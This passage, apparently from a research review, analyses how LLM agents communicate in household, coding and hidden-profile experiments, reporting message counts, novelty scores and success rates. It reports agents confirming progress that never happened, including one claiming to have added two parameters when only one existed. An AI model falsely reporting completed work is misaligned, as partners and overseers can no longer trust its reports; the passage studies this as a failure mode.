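Neither information novelty nor BSM takes account of earlier reports, so neither score can directly detect a repeated announcement. For example, in episode 771, from the costed condition, the agents had to put a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then move both to the kitchen shelves. At step 2,724 the robot reported that it had put the pineapple on a counter, and told the humanoid how to place the food beside it. This message named four things, two of them new to the humanoid by the paper's count, so its novelty was 0.50. Three steps later the robot reported that this phase was complete. The second message had a higher novelty score, 0.67, even though all three things it named had appeared in the first.

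The second message told the humanoid something new, that the first phase was over, but this did not affect the score. Both measures depend only on which objects a message names, so they also miss changes in an object's location or state. A report that the lamp is now in the entryway is useful to an agent that last saw it in the living room, but it scores zero on novelty if both agents have seen the lamp. Some of the fall in the scores for status reports could therefore come from useful progress reports about familiar objects.

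A score that compared each message with everything the receiver had seen or heard about would come closer to measuring repetition. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür already track this larger set for another purpose, so they could compute such a score from their existing records.

### Recounting the references

The counts behind the scores allow a check on how much the content of the messages changed.

| | Costed | Free |
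|---|---|---|
| References to objects | 511 | 375 |
| Seen only by the sender | 59 | 31 |
| Seen by both | 110 | 95 |
| Seen only by the receiver | 5 | 4 |
| Seen by neither | 337 | 245 |
| New share of all references | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| New share, leaving out objects seen by neither | 33.9% | 23.8% |

An object counts as new only if the sender alone has seen it. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür call references to objects that neither agent has seen "hallucinated" or "forecasted", and this section calls them ungrounded. References to new objects fall by about 3 percentage points as a share of all references, and by about 10 when ungrounded references are excluded.

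The choice also changes what the BSM scores mean. In the printed formula, M includes ungrounded references, and each one lowers the score just as a reference to a shared object would. If the overall scores weight all references equally, about 20 per cent of what senders had seen was new to the receiver under costed messaging, and about 31 per cent under free messaging. On this reading, only 0.033 of the 0.147 fall in BSM came from a smaller share of new objects in the messages. The other 0.114 came from the second term, because agents with free messages had seen more that was new to the receiver when they wrote.

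The timing of the messages may explain that difference. In Episode 315, which used free messages, the agents sent at least 17 messages in the first 13 steps, before their maps could overlap much. The first message printed from Episode 771 is from step 2,403.

If the ungrounded references are left out of the first term and the second term stays the same, BSM is about +0.14 for costed messages and −0.08 for free ones. This reverses the published reading of the costed condition, since among objects that at least one agent had seen, costed messages favoured the ones the receiver lacked. However, the published scores may already leave ungrounded references out. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür argue that finding more of these references would not affect BSM, which is true only if BSM ignores them. If it does, about 0.10 of the 0.147 fall came from the messages. Free messages score worse on every reading,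 but what agents chose to mention could account for anywhere from about a fifth to two thirds of the fall.

Another problem with the counts is that the automatic method recognised only the simulator's own names for objects, such as toy_pineapple_0, whereas agents with free messages usually wrote ordinary phrases such as "the lamp". As a check, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, find the references in 60 messages. If its count is correct, the automatic method caught 73 per cent of the references in costed messages but only 15 per cent in free ones.

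The published rates imply that GPT-4.1-mini found 10 new references in 11 costly messages and 7 in 49 free ones. The automatic method had found 7 of those 10 and 3 of those 7. If it missed new references at the same rates in the full data, its counts of 59 and 31 correspond to about 84 new references in the costly condition and 72 in the free one. These estimates are rough because the sample is very small, and they assume that the counts cover the same episodes. They suggest that free messaging passed on about as many new references in total, spread over three and a half times as many messages. This is better evidence of diluted information than the BSM scores, although it doesn't separate repetition from other uninformative talk.

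### From a false report to a finished phase

The direct evidence of repetition comes from transcripts. The fullest transcript printed is of Episode 315, which includes the false report about the kettle. Once the kettle, lamp and backpack were in the entryway, the agents had to put all three on a chair in the dining room. The silent pair met 83 per cent of the conditions, while the pair with free messages met none.

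After the humanoid's "correction", the robot answered "Got it", accepted that the kettle was already in the entryway, and agreed to look for the lamp. The next seven messages, which the paper omits, kept alternating between corrections and false confirmations.

By step 8 both agents had reported that they could not find the lamp and suggested moving on. At step 12 the robot proposed skipping to the last phase, using whatever was already in the entryway. One step later it reported finding nothing there except the kettle "that was moved there in Phase 1". At step 405 the humanoid reported that it had fetched the kettle, and at step 764 it said it was putting the kettle on the chair.

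According to the paper's notes on the transcript, the simulator never contained an electric kettle. But the silent pair met five sixths of the conditions, which would have been hard without one, so the simulator may have listed the kettle under another name. The score of zero still shows that the agents in the transcript achieved none of what they reported. Their accounts of searching are also doubtful, because both had reported exploring several rooms by step 8, and the humanoid later took about 360 steps to walk from the entryway to the dining room.

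The robot had looked for the kettle without finding it, which was evidence against the false claim. It disregarded this evidence when its partner "corrected" it, although the partner was relying on the robot's own earlier report. Checking the entryway before either agent replied would have been more useful than repeated confirmations.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say that the runs of near-identical "blocked" reports did not occur when an agent had to give up an action to send a message. They did not count the runs or the confirmation cascades, so it isn't known how many episodes contained either. They chose Episode 315 as an illustration, so it shows that such exchanges happen but not how often.

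False confirmation also occurred when messages were costly. In several of these episodes, one agent reported that a phase was complete, the other confirmed it, and both stopped planning with the task unfinished. Silent pairs on the same tasks kept working and finished them. A limit on repetition would not have helped, because the report and confirmation took only two messages.

Confirmation worked as it should in Episode 771. The robot explained its plan and asked the humanoid to wait for a status report before starting the second phase. The humanoid confirmed and repeated the condition it was waiting for, which gave the robot a chance to catch a misunderstanding. This pair met all the task's conditions, while the silent pair met a third of them. The humanoid's confirmation didn't use the simulator's name for any object, so the novelty score couldn't measure it.

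### Whether the cost of a message made the difference

According to the paper, sending a message used one step of the budget, so 3.76 messages took less than 0.2 per cent of even the smaller budget of 2,000 steps. The agents therefore cannot have failed because messages used up their time. But an agent that sent a message gave up its action for that turn, and this may have been enough to discourage idle replies.

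Making messages free also changed how agents sent and received them. When messages had a cost, an agent had to use one tool to send a message and another to read new ones. When messages were free, its partner's messages appeared automatically, and the format had room for a message alongside every action, which a model may fill just because it is there. Each arriving message also gave the receiving model another opportunity to reply. Together, these features could keep an exchange going even if the models ignored cost.

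The prompts may also have differed. According to the paper's description of the method, the costed and free conditions used the same two prompts. But the notes to the main results describe the ordinary free condition as encouraging messages, and Episode 315 has a similar label. If the notes and label are correct, the comparison of 3.76 with 13.35 messages involves a change in instructions as well as format.

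The prompt probably doesn't account for most of the increase. When messages were costly, encouragement raised the number per episode only from 3.76 to 4.18. When messages were free and talk was also encouraged, agents sent 19.15 per episode. Something about the free set-up evidently made them more talkative, but the experiment cannot show whether it was the lack of a cost, the message field or the automatic delivery. A further test could help separate these by keeping the free format but making the agent lose its action whenever it filled in the message field.

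If the 51-episode reading is right, nine of the 15 lost successes were also lost with costly messages, where Dongre and Hakkani-Tür saw no cascades. Even if cascades caused all six additional losses under free messaging, they would account for less than half of the total.

### Objects that neither agent had seen

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the drop in success mainly to ungrounded references, which made up 60 to 69 per cent of all references, depending on the condition. They argue that these references add things that may not exist to the receiver's picture of the house, which cancels the benefit of the accurate messages.

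To measure this, they compared two overlaps. The first is the number of objects both agents had seen, divided by the number that at least one had seen. The second is the same ratio, but it counts objects an agent's partner had mentioned as if the agent had seen them. If messages help the agents build a shared picture, the second overlap should be larger than the first. It was smaller by 0.15 under costed messaging and by 0.05 under free messaging. When they left out ungrounded references, the second overlap was larger, by 0.19 and 0.06 respectively.

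Part of the negative result comes from how the lists are updated. A mention adds an object to the receiver's list but not to the sender's. Suppose both agents have seen the same nine objects and the robot mentions a tenth that neither has seen. The humanoid's list now has ten objects and the robot's has nine, so the overlap drops from 1 to 0.9. This happens even if the task instruction told both agents about the tenth object. A plan to look for a lamp can also count as an ungrounded reference, just as a false report of finding it can.

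The classification may contain errors too. In Episode 771, the robot reported putting the pineapple on a particular counter in a particular kitchen. It would have had to see all three to do so, so only the fourth thing in the message, the toy food, could have been unseen. Yet the paper counts two of the four as seen by neither agent. Either the robot's report was false when sent, or the method missed something the robot had seen. The method used the last saved copy of each agent's map, which could have been out of date.

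Ungrounded references also don't explain well why free messaging was worse than costly messaging. Their share was almost the same, 65 per cent against 66 per cent, and free messaging had less measured damage to the shared picture despite its lower success. The automatic method missed most of the references in free messages, so their true ungrounded share may well have been higher. But Dongre and Hakkani-Tür don't report whether episodes with more ungrounded references failed more often. That would test their explanation more directly.

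The transcripts do support a narrower version of the claim. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür's poster describes a typical failure in which agents plan around an object they haven't seen, confirm progress that never happened, pass on the false belief and stop before the task is complete. In that sequence, an ungrounded reference does harm when an agent treats it as established and acts on it, and agents often do so because of a confirmation.

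### Training for a different kind of conversation

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür suggest that the agents talk this way because language models learn to converse in conditions unlike those of the household tasks. The models learn from text, mostly from exchanges between two parties in a single session, where words aren't tied to physical objects and an extra remark carries no penalty. In the house, they have to refer to real objects, allow for what their partner can't see, and keep track of a situation that changes as both of them act. A reply such as "Got it, Phase 1 is complete" fits a text conversation even when neither agent has moved the kettle.

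This explanation is plausible but untested. All three models had broadly similar training, and the experiment did not compare them with a model trained on cooperative physical work. The explanation also doesn't show on its own why the same model, Sonnet, sent 3.76 messages in one format and 13.35 in another. Training may give a model the habit of confirming, while the format determines how often it can do so. Other researchers have trained agents for dialogue in the same household environment, which allows a more direct test of whether training can change the habit.

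## Experiments with coding agents and shared message boards

In the household experiment, pairs of agents that could talk did worse than pairs that could not. Experiments with coding agents are larger and include newer models. In most of them, messages made little difference or helped slightly. Some of the newest models did much better when agents could share measurements on a message board.

### Two programmers on separate copies

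*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two agents a copy of the same program and a different feature to add. The 652 tasks came from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The two features in a task were always compatible, but in 77 per cent of tasks the reference solutions conflicted, usually because they changed the same stretch of code. Neither agent could see the other's assignment or changes. When both had finished, software merged their work and ran the tests for both features. The pair succeeded only if every test passed.

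The agents could send each other free-form messages, each of which used one of the sender's 100 allowed actions. Incoming messages appeared automatically in the receiver's context at its next step. In the household experiment, this happened only when sending a message didn't use an action. Khatua and colleagues also tested pairs without a message tool and single agents that had to build both features.

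These are the percentages of tasks completed. The single-agent figures are worked out from the published counts of successes.

| Model | One agent, both features | Pair without messages | Pair with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3 | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1 | 27.3 | 25.9 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2 | 14.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 21.6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6.3 | 3.4 | 4.6 |

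Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents completed about a quarter of the tasks, a little over half of what one agent completed alone. Messages can't explain this drop, because no model's success rate differed significantly between pairs that could talk and pairs that couldn't. GPT-5's success rate fell by 20 percentage points when two agents split the work, whether or not they could exchange messages.

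Splitting the work doesn't have to lower the success rate so much. In the version of the paper presented in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers completed nine tasks in ten under the same constraints, while agents completed three in ten. Pairs of the best models also failed about half of the tasks in which each agent could build its own feature when working alone, so weak programming can't fully explain the failures. The pairs also coordinated poorly, even when they could send messages.

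The messages did help agents avoid conflicting changes. With ordinary merging software, they raised the success rates of the two strongest models, GPT-5 from 13.9 to 20.4 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 12.3 to 16.7. But when ordinary merging failed, the evaluation tried keeping both agents' lines, and then used a small language model trained to resolve trivial conflicts. These methods recovered more of the work of pairs that worked without messages, and the advantage of messages disappeared. The finding that messages brought no gain therefore depends partly on the merging software.

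Agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and updates. Using steps this way probably did little harm in itself, since allowing agents more than 100 actions did not improve the results.

### How much of the talk was repetition

Khatua and colleagues had a language model search the conversations for unanswered questions, false claims and repetition. A conversation counted as repetitive if an agent resent the same information or sent nearly identical status reports. In one example, an agent reports that it has added a type for web addresses at lines 72 to 77 of a file, then repeats this in slightly different words. This test compares a message with earlier ones, which the novelty score in the household experiment did not do.

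The model had to quote both messages as evidence, give each conversation at most one label, and report nothing if the evidence was weak. These rules prevent false alarms but miss real cases. For example, a conversation with one unanswered question and ten identical status reports might be labeled only as unresponsive. The printed instructions also use the same code for repetition and for uncorrected false claims. This may be a misprint, but if the model received the instructions this way, it could have labeled some false claims as repetition.

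The paper's figure of 14.7 per cent for repetition comes from a separate analysis, in which GPT-5 sorted the failed pair runs by symptom. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 runs. The figure may be a share of labels instead of runs, because one run could receive several labels. More importantly, it covers only failed runs, and without the same count for successful runs, readers cannot tell whether repetition made failure more likely.

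A closer reading of 50 failures suggests that repetition was rarely the main problem. Khatua and colleagues attributed 26 per cent of these failures to poor communication, which includes repetition, vague messages and unanswered questions. In 42 per cent, an agent had clearly explained what it was doing and its partner carried on as if it hadn't. In the other 32 per cent, an agent failed to do what it had promised.

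The prompt also caused some of the repetition. It required each agent to send a final message summarising its work before it stopped, so an agent that had reported every change along the way had to report them all again. Khatua and colleagues added this rule because agents had been finishing without telling their partners, and found that it reduced incomplete handovers. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür saw runs of near-identical "blocked" reports only when sending a message didn't use up an action. Khatua and colleagues' agents gave up an action for each message and still repeated themselves, so this evidently doesn't prevent every kind of repetition.

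### The confirmation that was missing

One failed pair exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words but left out the confirmation it needed. Both agents had to extend a function that groups items in Jinja2, a library that fills in templates such as web pages. Agent 1 was adding an option to treat "CA" and "ca" as different, which had to be off by default. Agent 2 was adding an option to reverse the order of the groups. To avoid a conflict, agent 2 included both options in its version.

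Nearly all of the agents' messages were about which lines each would edit. Agent 1 mentioned that its option should match an existing function, which ignores capitalization. Agent 2 never read this back, and later reported that the option was on by default. Agent 1 didn't notice, and the merged program failed. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message stating the exact default would have prevented the failure. Reading back that value would have been more useful than another message about line numbers, which the agents had already settled.

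Agents also made false confirmations, saying they had done work that they hadn't. One promised to add two parameters to a program, then reported both as finished although only one was there. Its partner was working on a separate copy and had no way to check. If the agent had pasted the changed line of code into its message, the partner could have inspected it.

Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents may trust each other too little, because training teaches models to doubt claims they can't verify. In the household transcript, however, the robot seems to have trusted its partner too much, since it gave up its own correct observation when the partner contradicted it. In both cases, the agents would have done better with evidence they could check.

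### What helpful messages had in common

In some of the successful pairs, the agents divided the work and each explicitly confirmed the division. Khatua and colleagues call this "mutual confirmation" the mark of a successful division of roles. If only one agent announces who will do what, its partner may miss or misread the announcement, and neither can see the other's copy of the code to find out. One acknowledgement resolves this and a second would add little, so the useful exchange resembles the first two or three messages of the library example.

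The evidence for this is a reading of selected transcripts. Khatua and colleagues describe such exchanges as rare and do not report how often pairs that failed had also confirmed a division. They do report that 29.4 per cent of runs had a merge conflict when an agent's first message contained a plan, against 51.5 per cent otherwise. The difference held at seven of eight levels of difficulty, so it doesn't arise only because agents plan more on easy tasks. Runs without conflicts also had about two plans for every question, compared with 1.3 in runs with conflicts, though the questions were probably more a sign of trouble than a cause of it.

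Conversations that avoided conflicts were also more specific. They mentioned line numbers 32.6 times on average, against 22.5 in the others, and file paths 13.1 times, against 10.0. These counts are an imperfect measure of specificity because they also rise when an agent repeats the same line numbers. All of these comparisons concern merge conflicts, and agents can agree completely about where to edit but still disagree about what the code should do, as the Jinja2 pair did.

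### Newer coding agents

Two reports from later in 2026 repeat the comparison with newer models. In May, CooperBench (2026), the project that maintains the benchmark, published results for GPT-5.5. One agent working alone completed 56 per cent of the tasks and a pair sharing a version-control repository completed 51 per cent, a much smaller gap than GPT-5's. The model and the software had both changed, so the improvement can't be credited to either one alone. In September, *Relic* (2026) reported a larger gap for Claude Opus 4.6, which completed 26 tasks alone and 13 as a pair on 47 of the benchmark's tasks.

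The GPT-5.5 pairs also failed in a new way. In 32 per cent of cases, the agents copied each other's work until both had identical code with only one of the two features.

CooperBench also tested teams with a lead agent and a shared task list. An optional feature, called the protocol, had the lead spend turns prompting its partner to mark items as "done". Teams completed 61 per cent of tasks with the protocol and 62 per cent without it, and the median time was 4 minutes 23 seconds with it and 4 minutes 6 seconds without it. The partner's "done" marks were largely redundant because the lead had to combine and test the code in any case.

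In November, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) published a harder test in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*. In each task, two imagined developers ask their agents for changes to the same program without consulting each other. In the 70 complementary tasks, the two pieces of code had to fit together, for example by using the same format for a list. In the 85 contradictory tasks, the obvious solutions were incompatible, and the agents had to find a design that served both developers. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 35 of the complementary tasks and 50 of the contradictory ones, while three open-weight models, each run in two programming tools, worked on all 155.

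The agents either didn't know about each other, knew but couldn't talk, or could exchange messages. In a stricter version of messaging, called synchronization in the paper, the prompt told agents to announce each intended change and agree on it with their partner before continuing. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed and, in brackets, the tokens used relative to a single agent doing both jobs. The figures for open-weight models are averages.

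| Condition | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, both jobs | 62 (1.00) | 86 (1.00) | 60 (1.00) | 72 (1.00) |
| Aware, no messages | 26 (1.14) | 60 (1.21) | 19 (0.99) | 58 (1.04) |
| Messages | 20 (1.42) | 63 (1.43) | 24 (1.30) | 66 (1.18) |
| Synchronization | 22 (1.63) | 71 (1.43) | 27 (1.52) | 64 (1.30) |

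Messages brought small gains for the open-weight models, which were significant when Mediratta and colleagues pooled the results. The effect on Opus 4.8 is unclear, since its success rates of 20 and 26 per cent represent only 10 and 13 of 50 tasks. Messages used more tokens in every column. Synchronization, which is close to a test of compulsory confirmation, improved success little beyond ordinary messages. For the open-weight models, it added 3 points on contradictory tasks and lost 2 on complementary ones, using more tokens on both.

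The main problem in these conversations seems to have been that agents missed messages or read them late, rather than that they repeated themselves. According to a model's labels for the Opus 4.8 transcripts, 88 per cent of conversations about contradictory tasks, and 76 per cent of the rest, dealt with the piece of code that mattered. Most reached a definite agreement. But agents had to check for messages themselves, and they mostly did so at the start and end of a turn. About a third of messages went unread, and agents read only 21 to 23 per cent before making their first edit. After that edit, a warning about a shared function may come too late.

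Agents did better when they agreed on who owned the disputed code. In another condition, Mediratta and colleagues also gave each agent its partner's instructions. The agents then settled who would write the disputed part in 85 per cent of conversations about contradictory tasks, and these runs succeeded 61 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent for the others. Conflicts fell from 67 to 18 per cent of runs. The agents that settled ownership may have had easier tasks, so the agreement may not have caused the whole difference. Some pairs also agreed on a correct design but still failed, because each left the merging to the other or both avoided the disputed code.

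### An optional message board

The coding agents had to combine their work, but the agents in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) did not. The researchers ran five copies of a model at a time and gave each copy eight unknown mathematical functions. An agent could make a limited number of measurements, each giving a function's output at an input the agent chose, and use them to write a program that predicted the output at other inputs. Each agent was scored only on its own predictions.

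In the main comparison, all five agents had the same eight functions, though nobody told them this. Each agent could measure each function eight times, so pooling their results would give them 40 measurements per function. The prompt mentioned a shared message board but didn't mention the other agents or tell anyone to use the board.

The score for a function is 1/(1 + MSE), where MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions. Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing zero gives a score of about 0.5. The table shows averages over ten runs for the eight of 13 models that posted more than about one message per run.

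| Model | Score without board | Posts per run | Change in score with board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.02 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.600 | 6.9 | +0.01 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.583 | 8.2 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.615 | 4.6 | −0.01 |

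Argon's score rose to 0.943. If the error were the same for every function, its MSE would have fallen from about 0.59 to 0.06. Astra posted more than Argon and gained a third as much, so the number of posts doesn't explain the gains. No model clearly scored worse with the board. The small changes lower in the table mean little, because the scores of four models that never posted also changed by up to 0.02.

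Eichhorn and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra divide the posts into short units and label each by speech act. For Claude Fable 5.1, 92 per cent of the units were assertions, and none were requests for information or answers to questions. A typical Fable agent looked at the board, found it empty, solved its tasks alone and posted a summary at the end. With eight measurements per function, only 4 per cent of Fable agents read anything another agent had written, and with 16 or 32 none did. Most of Fable's posts introduced new information, so they weren't repetitive, but the effective information transfer was close to zero because hardly any agents read them.

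Sol and Astra asked for data more often and promised to share their own. Instructions made up 18 per cent of Argon's units, compared with 8 or 9 per cent for the other two, and Argon also made and accepted more proposals. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to "please HOLD your queries" while it worked out which inputs mattered. Another replied "I am holding all 8 of my queries per task", a useful confirmation because the first agent then knew how many measurements were still available. The agents then divided up the remaining measurements. In the matching Astra run, the agents didn't share results until they had used seven of their eight measurements, which left little to plan.

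The contrast is based on one run of each model. One of the models in the experiment assigned the labels, and no human checked them. The labels also provide little evidence about confirmation cascades. One category covers repeating earlier information without new support, and one agent did write that it had "ALREADY completed" a step it had reported before, but none of the ten published categories covers a bare acknowledgement.

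There is better evidence that these agents could stop posting when it was useless. When Sol agents had 16 measurements per function, they wrote about three and a half posts per run before any of them read a message, whether or not they shared functions. After that, they wrote another 31.8 posts per run if they shared all their functions and 7.7 if they shared none. In one run without shared functions, an agent compared its measurements with another's, reported that they didn't match, and didn't post again. Agents also don't always reply to messages. In a further test, Eichhorn and colleagues replaced the board with a written request for data in a shared folder. Of 150 GPT-6 Luna agents, 149 came across the request and none answered.

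How much agents posted did not always depend on how much they needed help. Sol and Astra agents had the most to gain from pooling their data when they had only four measurements per function, but they tended to ask for general advice and then describe their own methods, and their scores improved little. With 32 measurements, some agents decided they had enough data and didn't post, and the gains largely disappeared.

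### Whether free messages must do harm

Argon's results show that agents don't always do worse when they can message each other freely. They are weaker evidence about messages that don't use up a step. Eichhorn and colleagues describe posting as carrying no penalty, and a post did not affect an agent's measurements. But an agent could use only one tool per response and had at most 160 responses, so each post used up a step. The coding agents also had to use a tool to send a message. Unlike the household agents, the agents in these experiments could not attach a message to every action without giving up a step.

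Several other differences could explain why the board helped and the household messages didn't. Agents could ignore the board without penalty, because posts did not enter their context or start a new run. However, a third of the coding agents' messages went unread, so optional reading protects agents from useless messages at the risk of missing useful ones. The posts were also easier to check. An agent that doubted a reported measurement could repeat it if it had a measurement to spare, whereas the household humanoid had no comparable evidence for the robot's claim about the kettle. Each coding agent also had its own score, so one that trusted no other agent could still do reasonably well.

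The age of the models may matter as well. *CoCoBench* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, on simulated physical tasks closer to housework than to programming. Across four models, agents that planned separately succeeded on average 39.6 per cent of the time when they could communicate and 36.7 per cent when they could not. A single planner with everyone's information succeeded 48.0 per cent of the time, so communication closed about a quarter of the gap between separate planning and a single planner.

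## Experiments where each agent holds facts the others lack

The agents on the message board could each make some progress alone, but agents in a hidden-profile task can make little. The facts they all share point to the wrong answer, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among them. A group that spends its discussion on the shared facts will usually choose the wrong answer.

### A small hidden profile

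Suppose four agents advise a library on whether to buy a catalogue system called Alder or one called Birch. Eight facts of equal weight bear on the choice, five for Alder and three for Birch. All four agents know the three facts for Birch and one of the facts for Alder. Each agent also knows one more fact for Alder that the others don't.

| | Facts for Alder | Facts for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four agents | 1 | 3 |
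| Held by a single agent | 4 (one each) | 0 |
| Visible to any one agent | 2 | 3 |
| Held by the group as a whole | 5 | 3 |

Every agent starts with three facts for Birch and two for Alder, so it prefers Birch, although the group's combined facts favour Alder by five to three. An agent has to hear at least two of the others' private facts before it has more facts for Alder than for Birch. Repeating the shared facts, however often, only confirms the preference for Birch.

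Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced this design in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* and explained why private facts tend to stay private. A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each agent mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.3, a private fact comes up 30 per cent of the time and a fact known to all four agents comes up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Members also tend to argue for the option they already prefer, which here makes them less likely to mention a point in Alder's favour.

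In one experiment, groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of groups chose the strongest candidate. When the experimenters split that candidate's good points among the members, only 18 per cent did, despite a warning that members' information might differ. In one version, support for a weaker candidate rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent after. Students also remembered more of the winner's good points afterwards, most of which they had known from the start. Recall is an indirect measure of what they said to each other, but it suggests that the discussion mainly reminded them of facts they already shared.

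### Why a repeated fact looks like support

If the four agents each state everything they know once, the discussion contains 12 statements in favour of Birch and only 8 in favour of Alder, because all four state the same three facts about Birch. An agent will choose Birch if it counts statements and Alder if it counts distinct facts. The repeated statements would add evidence if each agent had tested Birch independently, but not if all four had read the same brochure.

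*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments in which people took a familiar opinion to be a widespread one. They did so even when they knew it was familiar only because one group member kept repeating it.

Language models make a similar mistake. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of notes from a four-agent discussion and asked them to make the decision. Each fact appeared once, with tags naming the agents who had stated it. When the shared facts favoured the wrong option, removing the tags raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy, for example, rose from 72.8 to 97.2 per cent. Shuffling the tags among the facts also helped the two smaller models tested this way, so the order of the notes can't explain the effect. Because the experimenters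 had handed out the facts themselves, a fact with four tags was no better supported than a fact with one. Tags can make one source look like several, as repeated messages can, though the two are not the same.

Giving rare facts priority doesn't solve the problem. Imel and colleagues tried filling short notes with the facts that the fewest agents had stated. Accuracy was 90 to 97 per cent when the private facts supported the right answer and the shared ones misled, but 18 to 40 per cent when the researchers reversed the arrangement. Over all arrangements, the method did no better than choosing facts at random. A reader can infer little about a fact's value from how often it comes up without knowing where the agents got it.

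### Hidden profiles for groups of language models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) includes a hidden-profile test of several Claude models. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties, and then voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups of Mythos 5 agents, and between 17 and 36 per cent of the time in groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts, by contrast, was right nearly every time.

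If four agents voted by coin toss, the better option would get at least three votes in 31 per cent of episodes, so most of these groups gained little or nothing from their private facts. Anthropic compares the result to research in which people either never volunteered their private facts or stopped pressing them once a consensus had formed. It doesn't report how often agents did each of these things, or how often they repeated shared facts.

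Making agents trust each other more would be risky, because the willingness to believe a lone dissenter that helps in a hidden-profile task can hurt when the dissenter is lying. In a companion test, an agent relied on reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85 per cent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

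Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, for a larger study, *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. In one task, four agents choose between three places of refuge. All of them know that West City lies across a bridge and East Town through a tunnel, and that both are well prepared. Each agent also knows one fact that the others lack. One knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading to the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. The right answer is the third place, North Hill, but the clues rule out the other two routes only when combined, so an agent can't easily tell that its own fact matters.

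GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the tasks. Li and colleagues kept a task only if agents with all the facts were right at least 80 per cent of the time, and agents with only their own share were right at most 20 per cent of the time before discussion. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. Groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent.

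Longer discussions did not reliably improve accuracy. On three tasks with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose from 10.8 per cent after five rounds to 23.3 per cent after 15, then fell to 13.3 per cent after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that the extra rounds reinforced a wrong consensus, but with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. Discussion also helped larger groups less. It raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, though the groups of three and seven worked on different tasks.

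The transcripts suggest that early agreement partly explains the weaker groups' results. Agents in those groups wrote messages such as "I agree—let's choose East Town" before members had shared their private facts. An agent in a stronger group wrote "Your point about the dam is new to me". This is also an acknowledgement, but it shows the others that members hold different facts, which gives them a reason to keep sharing.

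Li and colleagues added everything each agent knew to its first message to find out whether agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3 to 98.2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the refuge task, this procedure would produce 32 statements, 21 of which repeat a shared fact that another agent has already stated. The repetition evidently did little harm once the private facts were also stated. The number of tags did sway the models in the tasks of Imel and colleagues, but there the right option led by only a small margin, so a little extra weight on the shared facts could change the decision.

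Without such a procedure, most private facts may never appear. When Imel and colleagues let DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agents discuss the HiddenBench tasks freely, the agents stated only 1.7 per cent of their private facts in full. A model that then read the whole transcript chose correctly 25.6 per cent of the time, less often than a model with no notes (35.9 per cent) or one with all the facts (89.7 per cent). The 1.7 per cent figure comes from text matching, which misses paraphrases, and some of the omissions resulted from the prompt, which asked agents to keep each reply to one or two sentences.

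An illustration in *Consilience* (2026) shows both problems. Three agents take turns speaking as they choose between two apartments. They keep repeating the evidence they share and settle on the wrong apartment, although their private clues together favour the other one.

### Redundant sharing in a puzzle game

HiddenBench measures whether a group gets the answer right, but not how many of its messages repeat old information. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2025) counted redundant sharing and treated it as an error.

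In their game, two agents sit on opposite sides of a table and sort objects into four bins. Each agent knows only some of the rules about where the objects belong, such as that two particular objects go in the same bin, and can reach only its own side and the middle. On its turn, an agent can move an object, share a rule or ask for information. Sharing a rule uses up the turn, so the agent can't also move an object. The agents can't send a bare acknowledgement, so confirmation cascades can't occur, though agents can still repeat themselves.

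The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Peng and colleagues trained on example games. In these versions the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. The verifier is a program that checks the model's proposed actions.

| What agents could do | Sharing that was redundant (%) | The same, with verifier (%) | Games won (%) | The same, with verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
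| Share and ask | 59.9 | 39.4 | 58.7 | 89.3 |
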